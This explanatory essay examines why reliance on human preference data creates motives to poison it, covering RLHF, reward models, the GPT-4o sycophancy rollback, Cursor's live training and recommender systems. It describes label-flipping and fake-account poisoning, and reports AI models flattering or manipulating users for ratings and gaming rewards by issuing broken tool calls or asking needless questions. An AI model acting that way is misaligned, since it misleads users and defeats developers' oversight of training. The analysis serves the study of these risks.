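# Why dependence on human preference data gives people a motive to manipulate it

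## Learning from human preferences and what manipulating them means

Preference data are records of which outputs people chose, rated well, kept or used. Companies collect them to train or rank AI systems. Chatbots, image generators, coding assistants and recommender systems for products and videos all learn from them to some degree. Developers rely on preference data because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good film, but most people can say which of two they like better. The best-known technique for training chatbots on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

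A system that learns from people's judgements will also learn from false ones, and anyone who can alter the records of those judgements can alter the system for everyone who uses it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, argued that the reliance of influential systems on preference data "creates a strong motivation for malicious actors" to skew it. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how the data shape a system's behaviour, because that determines who can interfere and what they can achieve.

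### Three forms of preference data

In a pairwise choice, a rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. A rater is anyone whose judgement enters the data, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary user. Raters can often also indicate how much better one output is. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and notes that some early projects used eight-point scales, which rule out ties. Training usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which output won. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request and learns from the one the user selects.

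A pairwise choice shows only which of two answers a person preferred, and both may be wrong. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT answers so similar in content that a choice between them would carry almost no information.

A single rating is a thumbs up, a thumbs down, or a score from one to five that a user gives to one output on its own. Collecting these ratings costs the company very little, because users give them during ordinary use and don't need a second answer for comparison.

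With implicit feedback, the developer infers a preference from behaviour, such as a click, a purchase or an accepted code edit, without asking for a rating. It is the most plentiful form of feedback and the hardest to interpret. A person may click on a headline out of irritation, or accept a suggested line of code and delete it a minute later, and the record of the click or acceptance looks the same as any other.

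Developers can turn ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated answer to a request with a lower-rated one, and pairs into ratings by labeling each winner good and each loser bad. A false thumbs-up can therefore become a false comparison, and whether the rater gave a rating or a comparison makes little difference to the trained system.

### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons are awkward to train on directly, so most methods first turn them into scores. The standard tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, a close relative of the formula behind chess ratings. It assigns every output a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends on the two scores as follows:

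P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), so the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. A gap of zero gives an even split, and a gap of 2 gives about 88% for A.

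In practice, developers start with people's choices and work out the scores from them. If 100 people compare A with B and 73 pick A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. Real datasets rarely contain 100 judgements of the same pair, and the system will have to score answers that no rater has seen. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a request and an answer and outputs a score. Training adjusts the network so that the formula, applied to its scores, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

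That penalty is larger for records that disagree with the reward model. If the model already scores A above B by 1, a record that prefers A incurs a penalty of 0.31, and one that prefers B incurs 1.31. The record that prefers B also has about 2.7 times as much influence on the gap between the scores (0.73 against 0.27). This is useful when raters are honest, because the model should learn most where it is most wrong. But it also means that a false record influences the model more than each true record it contradicts.

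The single score leaves out much about people's preferences. In *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the textbook, Lambert observes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the options are complex, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent a circular preference, so the reward model fits the closest scores it can and treats the remaining disagreement as noise. Many false labels can pass as noise too.

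### From scores to a trained chatbot

OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early version of the whole procedure. The researchers trained an initial model to write summaries, had people compare summaries, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to tune the summariser to score highly on the reward model.

Two years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to all kinds of requests and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. To provide the preference data, contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers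 yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons.

In the last stage the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the language model from chasing the score into nonsense, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

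adjusted score = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model under training gives to its answer, p_start is the probability that the model from the imitation stage gave to that answer, and β sets how strict the penalty is. The industry adopted the method because of its results. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

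No person judged any answer during that last training run. Instead, a network trained on the opinions of about 40 people scored the answers, so their opinions stood in for everyone's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly their contractors and themselves. This is efficient for an honest developer, since a modest number of judgements can shape answers to an unlimited number of requests, but it gives a dishonest rater the same reach. A false comparison shifts the scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the model towards whatever scores well, including answers that no rater compared.

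### Training without a reward model, or without raters

Several newer methods change parts of this recipe, and they differ in how much human judgement they still need.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs without building a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Training on each pair raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also needs no reward model, and it uses a label of good or bad for each answer instead of pairs. This suits the feedback that companies get for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) points out that users mostly leave thumbs up or down and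 seldom compare two answers to the same prompt. Both methods still learn from preference data, and a false label affects the language model directly instead of through a reward model.

Verifiable rewards make a bigger difference because the training score comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct, rather than from human raters. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of training as "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because it uses no outside preference labels. The paper assumes a single trusted operator, and acknowledges that other researchers have poisoned such training where untrusted computers generate the answers. The larger limit is that no comparable check exists for whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a piece of advice is wise.

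For matters like those, developers can have another AI model do the judging, often against written principles or a scoring guide. Many teams new to the field do this to avoid the expense of human raters. Lambert puts even a smaller data contract at around $500,000. Human preferences may still influence the AI model's judgements, since it may have been trained on them. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models, but according to Lambert, professional workforces of human raters still produce the datasets for the most popular language models.

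### What counts as preference poisoning

Preference poisoning means putting false or slanted entries into preference data to change what a system learns. Its simplest form is the label flip, which reverses a recorded preference so that the rejected option counts as the preferred one. An attacker with more access could also insert new entries, with their own requests and answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the malicious annotator who can change only the label as arguably the most realistic case. Wu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can change only labels, because the developer normally fixes the options in advance. The poisoning rate is the share of training entries that the attacker controls. The attacker's aim may be promotion, which raises the score of a chosen output or product, or demotion, which lowers it.

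A rater with honest but unusual taste can leave exactly the same record as an attacker. Suppose most raters like long, warm answers and one rater likes short, blunt ones. That rater's choices will repeatedly contradict the majority, much as an attacker's would, but they belong in the data. Only the attacker intends to misreport, and the dataset doesn't record intentions. Disagreement on this scale is normal: the trained contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, even after a screening test and with detailed instructions. There is also no settled method for deciding whose taste should count. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback without bias when preferences are highly subjective.

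A harder case is an enthusiast who sincerely prefers one company's product and says so from ten accounts. Each entry is true, but together they make one person's preference look like that of ten people. This also counts as poisoning if the purpose is to influence the system.

Careless rating is easier to distinguish from manipulation, at least in its effects. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes adversarial poisoning from the noise that arises when tasks are difficult, experts are scarce and annotators differ systematically. The simplest sort of noise, a rater who answers at random, weakens a preference without reversing it, because random answers favor neither option on average. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, 73 people picked A, a gap of about 1. If 20 of the 100 had answered by tossing a coin, the expected share for A would fall to about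 68% and the gap to 0.77. If an attacker instead flipped 20 of the choices for A, every change would favor B, so A's share would fall to 53% and the gap to 0.12. Four more flips would put B ahead.

Planting text is separate from preference poisoning but has a similar purpose. Someone may fill web pages with praise for a product, hoping that a chatbot will absorb it during pretraining, the early stage in which a language model learns from huge quantities of text, or find it later while searching the web. This changes the text the model takes in, whereas preference poisoning changes which of its possible answers the training rewards. The two need different access and different defences, and evidence that one works is only weak evidence about the other. Preference poisoning differs in the same ways from slipping bad example answers into the imitation stage, where the attacker writes the text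 the model copies.

A model can also learn to manipulate its raters without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated user feedback and found that the chatbots learned to deceive or manipulate users for better ratings, even when only 2% of the users were susceptible.

### The argument in five premises

Wu and colleagues state their claim about motive in a sentence and devote most of their paper to showing that the attack is possible. These are different matters. A lock may be easy to pick on a shed with nothing in it. To get from dependence on preference data to a strong motive for corrupting it, the argument needs five premises:

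1. Influential systems depend on preference data. Wu and colleagues name conversational agents, recommender systems and autonomous control, which includes self-driving cars.
2. Outsiders can write to the data. The paper points to anonymous collection over the internet, where an attacker might sign up as an annotator, bribe existing ones, create fake accounts or infect users' devices.
3. Someone gains more than the attempt costs. Here the authors offer examples, among them a firm that wants a competitor's product to rank lower and a malicious actor who wants a chatbot to withhold information about vaccines.
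4. A small amount of false feedback is enough. This is the premise the authors test by experiment, with a poisoning rate of 0.3% sufficing in their most extreme case.
5. Detection is unlikely. Preferences have no correct answer to check against, so even a manual review may take a false label for an unusual opinion. The authors add that a fall of more than ten percentage points in a reward model's accuracy need not arouse suspicion, since people disagree so much anyway.

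The argument fails for any system that lacks either dependence or access, because manipulation would then be pointless or impossible. The other premises are matters of degree and can make up for one another. If very few false entries suffice, the attempt takes little effort and leaves little evidence. If discovery is likely and would have serious consequences, only a large gain would justify the risk. A premise may also hold for one kind of system and fail for another. For example, outsiders have easier access to a shopping site that accepts reviews from anyone than to a laboratory that employs a few dozen screened contractors.

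A motive depends on what people believe, so a seller who wrongly thinks that fifty fake ratings will influence a chatbot has as much reason to buy them as one who is right. Attempts at manipulation therefore show that the motive exists, but they are not evidence that the method works. Laboratory attacks can provide that evidence, though a successful one doesn't show that anyone outside the laboratory wants to use the method. The following sections examine the premises in turn, starting with how far today's systems depend on preference data.

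## Chatbots, coding tools and vehicles trained on human feedback

AI companies use preference data in at least three ways, and a false rating does different damage in each. As a training reward, the data push the model towards answers that people rated well, so a false rating changes what the model learns. As a release gate, they help a company decide whether a new version should replace the old one. Enough false ratings at that point could lead the company to release a worse version or hold back a better one, though they can't change what the model learns. As a measure of quality, the data only inform opinions about a finished model. Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons as a reward to train InstructGPT, then as a measure when they reported that people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3. Visitors' votes on Arena, a site that ranks chatbots, are also mostly a measure.

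These uses overlap, because a company that tracks a measure will usually try to raise it, and the measure then guides training even if no training program uses it directly. The distinction still helps in judging how much a system depends on its raters. A company can ignore a misleading measure as soon as it notices the problem, and it can reverse a bad release. But a distorted reward has already changed the model's parameters, so the company has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy to remove the reward's influence.

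### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public evidence that a leading chatbot depends on its users' ratings is a failed update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts.

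By then OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, it trained the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These rewarded answers that were correct, helpful and safe, that followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and that users liked. The weight given to each signal shaped the model's behaviour.

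The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people leave in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

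OpenAI didn't give the weights, but invented numbers show how a minor signal can decide the outcome. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.70 on the main signal and 0.50 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.66 and 0.80. If user approval makes up 5% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.690 to 0.667. At 15%, the flattering answer wins by 0.681 to 0.670. The result switches at about 12%, even though the main signal still has most of the weight, because the two answers score almost the same on the main signal and far apart on user approval. If the flattering answer were also plainly wrong and scored 0.20 on the main signal, it would lose by 0.670 to 0.290 at 15%.

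The update then went through OpenAI's usual review, which included automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, and sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model to see whether it felt right. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with those of users who kept the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

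The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User ratings therefore contributed to the failure both as a training reward and as a test before release. The test probably missed the fault because training had made the model better at winning users' immediate approval, and OpenAI was partly testing for that same approval. A test like this can stop an update that users dislike, but it will pass one that they like for bad reasons. It would also protect against some kinds of deliberate manipulation better than others. Honest users in the test would mark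 ChatGPT down if false ratings had made it rude, but hardly any would notice if false ratings had made it slightly kinder to one brand of headphones.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions false ratings or suggests an attack. Sincere users pressed the thumbs-up when an answer pleased them. The episode is evidence that ChatGPT's behaviour depended on what users rated well. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and said that each of the changes may have contributed and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It reported no test of the thumbs signal on its own, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

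In the shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. It was also exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour, which 500 million people a week encountered at the time. In the longer account, OpenAI also committed to blocking a release over problems of behaviour or personality even when the A/B test looked good, and planned an optional early testing phase for users who wanted to give feedback before a launch. Blocking releases this way shifts some of the power to decide from users to staff, whose judgement is harder for an outsider to influence. The early testing phase may give outsiders more influence, because the testers choose themselves.

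### What developers disclose about current assistants

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is unusually frank, and no company has to publish a similar one for each new model. The regular sources are help pages about the use of customers' data, summaries of training content published under the European Union's AI Act, and system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its abilities and safety tests. These sources show that the three largest American developers still collect preference data, but they contain much less information about how far the newest models depend on it.

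Google states its use of human-preference data most plainly. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists instruction examples, reinforcement learning data and human preferences among the material for post-training, the stage that turns a model which predicts text into an assistant. The summary covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not the newer Gemini 4. In it, Google also states that it trains AI models on people's chats with its Gemini apps, with their consent where the law requires it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the same three kinds of data, but the list doesn't show their proportions or whether the preferences came from contractors or the public. In its *Google Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grades developers on openness,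 gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

Anthropic describes a training procedure close to InstructGPT's in its notice on model training, in which human reviewers evaluate the model's responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It also lists conversations that users submit as feedback as a source of training data. In addition to human ratings, the company uses Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.

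Anthropic gives less detail about particular models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards, confirms that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. But the section on training doesn't explain how those preferences are used or give any amounts. It mentions only "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to align the model's behaviour with the principles in the company's constitution. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card for the model that followed in November, found no meaningful differences in the training section. An earlier news article, *Behold Mythos!*, listed the training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

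OpenAI's use of human preference data is the hardest to determine. In the short training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company explains that reinforcement learning teaches its models to reason before they answer and to follow its policies, but it doesn't mention human feedback. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI states that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, that it generated synthetic data with its earlier models, and that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. The summary doesn't mention ratings or comparisons. This is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra learned without them, since the standard form for these summaries has a question about user data but none about preferences. Google volunteered information about preferences under a general heading,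 which OpenAI used to describe languages and formats.

If a person who has opted out of training rates a response with the thumbs buttons, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation around the rating, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic has a similar rule for its consumer products. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole conversation related to a thumbs rating for up to five years, and may train models on it after removing the link to the user's identity. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data, so its raters are mostly individuals with personal accounts.

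These pages give the companies permission to use ratings, but don't show whether they do. The word "may" would apply whether ratings were a central reward signal or were never looked at. Even when a company trains on a rated conversation, the rating might not affect the reward. Engineers could use the conversation as a source of realistic requests, or to find common failures and write better examples, and then discard the rating. Staff would still have learned something from the rating, but a false one would mostly waste their time.

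The companies say on official pages that ratings may train their models, but they don't publish how much influence the ratings have. This matters to the motive for manipulation because a would-be manipulator can't find out whether a thousand ratings would have any effect. Anyone who wanted evidence before spending money would have to look for a product whose makers explain how its users train it.

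### How Cursor trains on its users' behaviour

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, is such a product. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains the model on the suggestions that people accept and reject. They note that most language model developers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months, while Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day and trains on how users respond.

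Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Many of those requests produce no feedback because the model shows a suggestion only when its confidence is high enough. Much of the task is learning when not to show one, since frequent wrong suggestions distract people from their work.

To explain the training, Jackson and colleagues use a simplified reward. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it shows no suggestion. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

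0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion that people accept 30% of the time therefore earns 0.05 on average, and one that they accept 20% of the time loses 0.05. The model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. This threshold follows from the rewards, so nobody has to program it into the model. The company's real formula also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

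Acceptance data can affect what users see without entering a model's training. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used a small separate model to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score predicted acceptance, though the signal behind it is unknown. They preferred to change Tab itself so that it wouldn't produce the bad suggestions. Their method needs reactions to the current version's suggestions, so speed matters. Rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step took them one and a half to two hours.

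The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from removing unwanted ones. If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of every 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

Cursor has since applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks on request. The company deploys a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with it. It then converts their responses into rewards and uses these to adjust the model. It tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if there is no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, according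 to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

Jackson and colleagues report modest gains. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. They give no margins of error. Two of the three figures measure the kind of user behaviour that the company trains on, so they are stronger evidence that training changed that behaviour than that the code got better. CursorBench provides a separate check, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time for the slow hands-on testing in which OpenAI's experts sensed a problem with GPT-4o, and Jackson and colleagues don't describe any such testing.

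Small faults in how behaviour is converted into rewards have visibly affected Composer. The company at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command for a tool, such as a request to read a file. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad rating. The company fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it earned no penalty for code it didn't write. If the reward had stayed the same, it would have edited less and less. Staff noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

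In both cases the company's own rules were at fault, not lying users, and the company's engineers found the problems because the model's overall behaviour changed. But a model that responds so readily to an accidental quirk in its feedback would presumably also respond to a deliberate one, if it were large enough. Jackson and colleagues describe the feedback as noisy and need large batches of it to see any progress, so a handful of odd responses would probably disappear in the average.

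They also argue that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with cheating. In a simulated exercise, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real programmers with work to finish will object to bad code. This is a good defence against a model that exploits its reward, but not against false feedback, because it relies on users being honest. Frequent updates let the company replace a bad version within hours, but they also let someone who wants to influence the model quickly see whether an attempt had any effect.

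The company is considering versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. These would learn from far fewer people than the general model does, so each person's behaviour would have far more influence on the model. A disgruntled employee would already belong to such a private group, though an outsider would have trouble joining it.

### Verifiable rewards and AI feedback

The most serious objection to the premise is that human ratings matter less than they did when Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024. Developers have moved much of their training to automatic checks and AI judges. Even Cursor, which is more open than its competitors about training on live use, still trains models like Composer mainly on simulated coding tasks, and Jackson and colleagues report that this has worked very well. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes reinforcement learning for reasoning but doesn't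 mention human feedback. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles as well as on people's ratings. Where automatic checks supply the whole reward, there is no preference data to poison.

None of these companies has published the share of training that each method accounts for, and even those shares might not show how much human preferences affect the result. As in the invented example of the frank and flattering answers, a signal with a small weight can determine the choice between two answers that score almost equally on the more heavily weighted signals. Automatic checks leave many such near-ties, since two programs can pass the same tests even if one is much harder to read.

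A check can't easily show what the user intended. A programmer may ask for a small repair and receive a complete redesign that passes every test. Jackson and colleagues found that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it", and they train on live use largely for that reason. Models that imitate users exist, but they introduce errors of their own. Similarly, no test of the finished code would reveal whether a clarifying question was helpful or evasive, because that depends on what the user had already made clear.

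Judging a chatbot's manner also still depends on people. Manner includes how warm and how long an answer is, how willing the chatbot is to disagree, and how it treats someone in distress. The GPT-4o update went wrong in its manner, at a time when more people were turning to ChatGPT for what OpenAI called "deeply personal advice". An AI judge with a written guide can score these qualities, and OpenAI took a step in that direction when it decided to add tests for sycophancy. But somebody has to decide how much warmth is too much, and developers usually check a guide by comparing the AI judge's scores with people's.

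An AI judge trained partly on human ratings may pass the effects of false ratings on to other models. Synthetic data could do the same. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. If false user ratings had shaped those earlier models, some of the effect might carry over to GPT-6 Astra without any new ratings. Filtering and the large amount of other data would probably weaken the effect.

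However, much of the remaining human judgement comes from employees, who write the principles, design the tests and set the weights of the reward signals. These decisions shape a model more than any individual rating does, and an outsider can't alter them by pressing a button. Automation has therefore reduced the part of training that false feedback could corrupt, even though people still make the important choices.

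The remaining reliance on human ratings leaves room for commercial and political manipulation, which is mostly about matters that no test can settle, such as which of two similar products to recommend or how favourably to describe a politician. A developer can write a rule against favouring brands and have an AI judge enforce it. The judge would catch blatant promotion but would have more difficulty detecting a slight difference in enthusiasm between two honest-sounding recommendations. The move away from human ratings has helped most with correctness in code and mathematics, where an advertiser already had little to gain.

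### Vehicles

Wu and colleagues also name autonomous control, the category that includes self-driving cars, but the evidence from chatbots and code editors doesn't apply to it. Engineers can check much of good driving automatically. In a simulator, for example, they can score whether a car stopped at a red light without asking for anyone's opinion. A car can also learn by copying recordings of human drivers. Those recordings aren't preference data, because they show what people did rather than which of two ways of driving someone preferred.

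Preferences can guide the remaining choices, such as how sharply to brake, how long to wait for a gap in traffic, or how much space to leave a cyclist beyond the legal minimum. Raters could compare two recorded manoeuvres, and passengers could score their rides. A driver who takes back control also gives implicit feedback, but it is hard to interpret because the driver may have seen a danger or just decided to make a stop.

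A particular carmaker may not train on such data, even if they would be useful. Evidence that a vehicle depends on passenger feedback has to come from its developer's account of the training, which would need to treat comfort and safety separately. If a car learned from its passengers how gently to brake, but fixed rules and simulated crashes governed when it braked, a manipulator would have very little influence over it. False feedback from passengers would also be slow to produce, since each rating would require a ride.

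## Recommender systems and their record of fake ratings and clicks

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts, products and songs to show a person next. They depend on preference data more openly than chatbots or self-driving cars do, because they predict what each person will like mainly from what people click, watch, rate and buy. People have falsified those signals for more than twenty years, so recommenders are the best source of evidence about the motive to manipulate preference data.

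### How clicks and surveys become a ranking

Most large recommenders collect a few thousand candidate items, predict how the person will react to each, combine the predictions into one score and sort by it. The social network X has published an unusual amount of detail about these steps. In the description that accompanies its code, X (2026) explains that a model based on its Grok language model reads a person's history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post it then estimates the probability of many separate actions, including liking the post, replying to it, blocking its author and reporting it. The ranking score is a weighted sum:

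score = Σ weight × P(action)

X released the working weights of its recommender system on August 13, 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Welcome actions have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. A blog post on the release, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives the weight of a like as 0.5, a reply as 5, a copied link as 20 and a report as −234. Rare actions have large weights partly because their probabilities are tiny.

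Suppose the model predicts that a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, 0.5% of replying, 0.05% of copying the link and 0.01% of reporting it. The positive terms add up to 0.060 and the report term subtracts 0.023, which leaves a score of about 0.037. If the predicted chance of a report doubled to 0.02%, the score would fall by nearly two thirds, to 0.013.

The formula uses the model's prediction of how likely one viewer is to report a post, not a count of reports already made, so the claim that spread after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes, is wrong. For false reports to change the formula's result, a group would have to teach the model that other viewers were likely to report the post too. The blog post notes that coordinated reports might still affect training or moderation, which the formula doesn't cover.

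X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75 and reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. It can also lift one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. Such a post has few honest reactions, so fake ones would make up a larger share of the total.

Published code is limited evidence of how a recommender system works. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code X released in 2025 and found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The August release supplied many of the missing numbers, but outsiders still can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

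Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains its recommender much as OpenAI trained InstructGPT, but with implicit feedback instead of contractors' rankings. The OneRec Team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that represents each video as three tokens and generates recommendations the way a language model generates words. The model first learns from the videos that Kuaishou's older system showed people. Then, for reinforcement learning, it generates 512 candidates for each of a random 1% of users, and a reward model trained on signals such as clicks, viewing and likes scores them. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that used DPO with a reward model.

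The next version uses viewers' behaviour directly as the reward. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same person's record for videos of similar length. If a person watched 18 of 20 comparable videos for no longer than this one, it scores 0.9. The top quarter of viewings in each training batch count as +1, unless the viewer gave negative feedback. An explicit "dislike" counts as −1, and the system ignores all other viewings. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that using real behaviour reduces the risk of the recommender exploiting flaws in a reward model. As with Cursor's live training, that defence depends on users being honest, because the system compares a fake account's viewings with that account's own history, which is also fake.

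Training the new version on the reward model increased comments on Kuaishou's main app by 15.5% and time spent in the app by 0.27%, compared with the first OneRec. Training it on behaviour increased comments by only 0.9% and time by 0.30%. The team ran its tests on a share of the traffic on two apps that together have 400 million daily users, and it kept the reward built on watch time. In a system like that, faking a view would have somewhat more effect than faking a comment, which would have little.

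Meta adds surveys because people often watch videos they don't much care about. It asks randomly chosen Facebook users to rate, from one to five, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how the company converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them from the main system's existing predictions. The small model's output then becomes another input to the ranking. The model identified what interested people with 71.5% accuracy, against 59.5% for the earlier rules. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4% and low ones fell 6.84%.

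Meta collects only thousands of survey answers a day and uses a small model to predict how everyone else would answer. Each answer therefore has far more influence than a click on a "like" button, but a manipulator can't volunteer to give one. Someone with a hundred fake accounts could like a video at any time, but would have to wait for Meta to survey those accounts, and then for the survey to follow the video they were targeting.

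Feedback also affects the person who gives it more than anyone else. Meta said in *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) that pressing its new "Show More" or "Show Less" button would temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of that reel and similar ones, to suit the user's preferences. A manipulator gains nothing by filling a fake account's feed with a favoured product, so the false signals have to change the parts of the model that all users share. The first researchers in the field studied this problem.

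### Fake profiles in early recommenders

Most recommender systems of the 1990s and early 2000s used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar taste. To predict someone's rating of a film, the system might find the 20 users whose past ratings best match that person's and average those users' ratings of the film. If all 20 gave it three stars, the prediction is 3, but replacing five of them with fake profiles that gave it five stars raises the prediction to 3.5.

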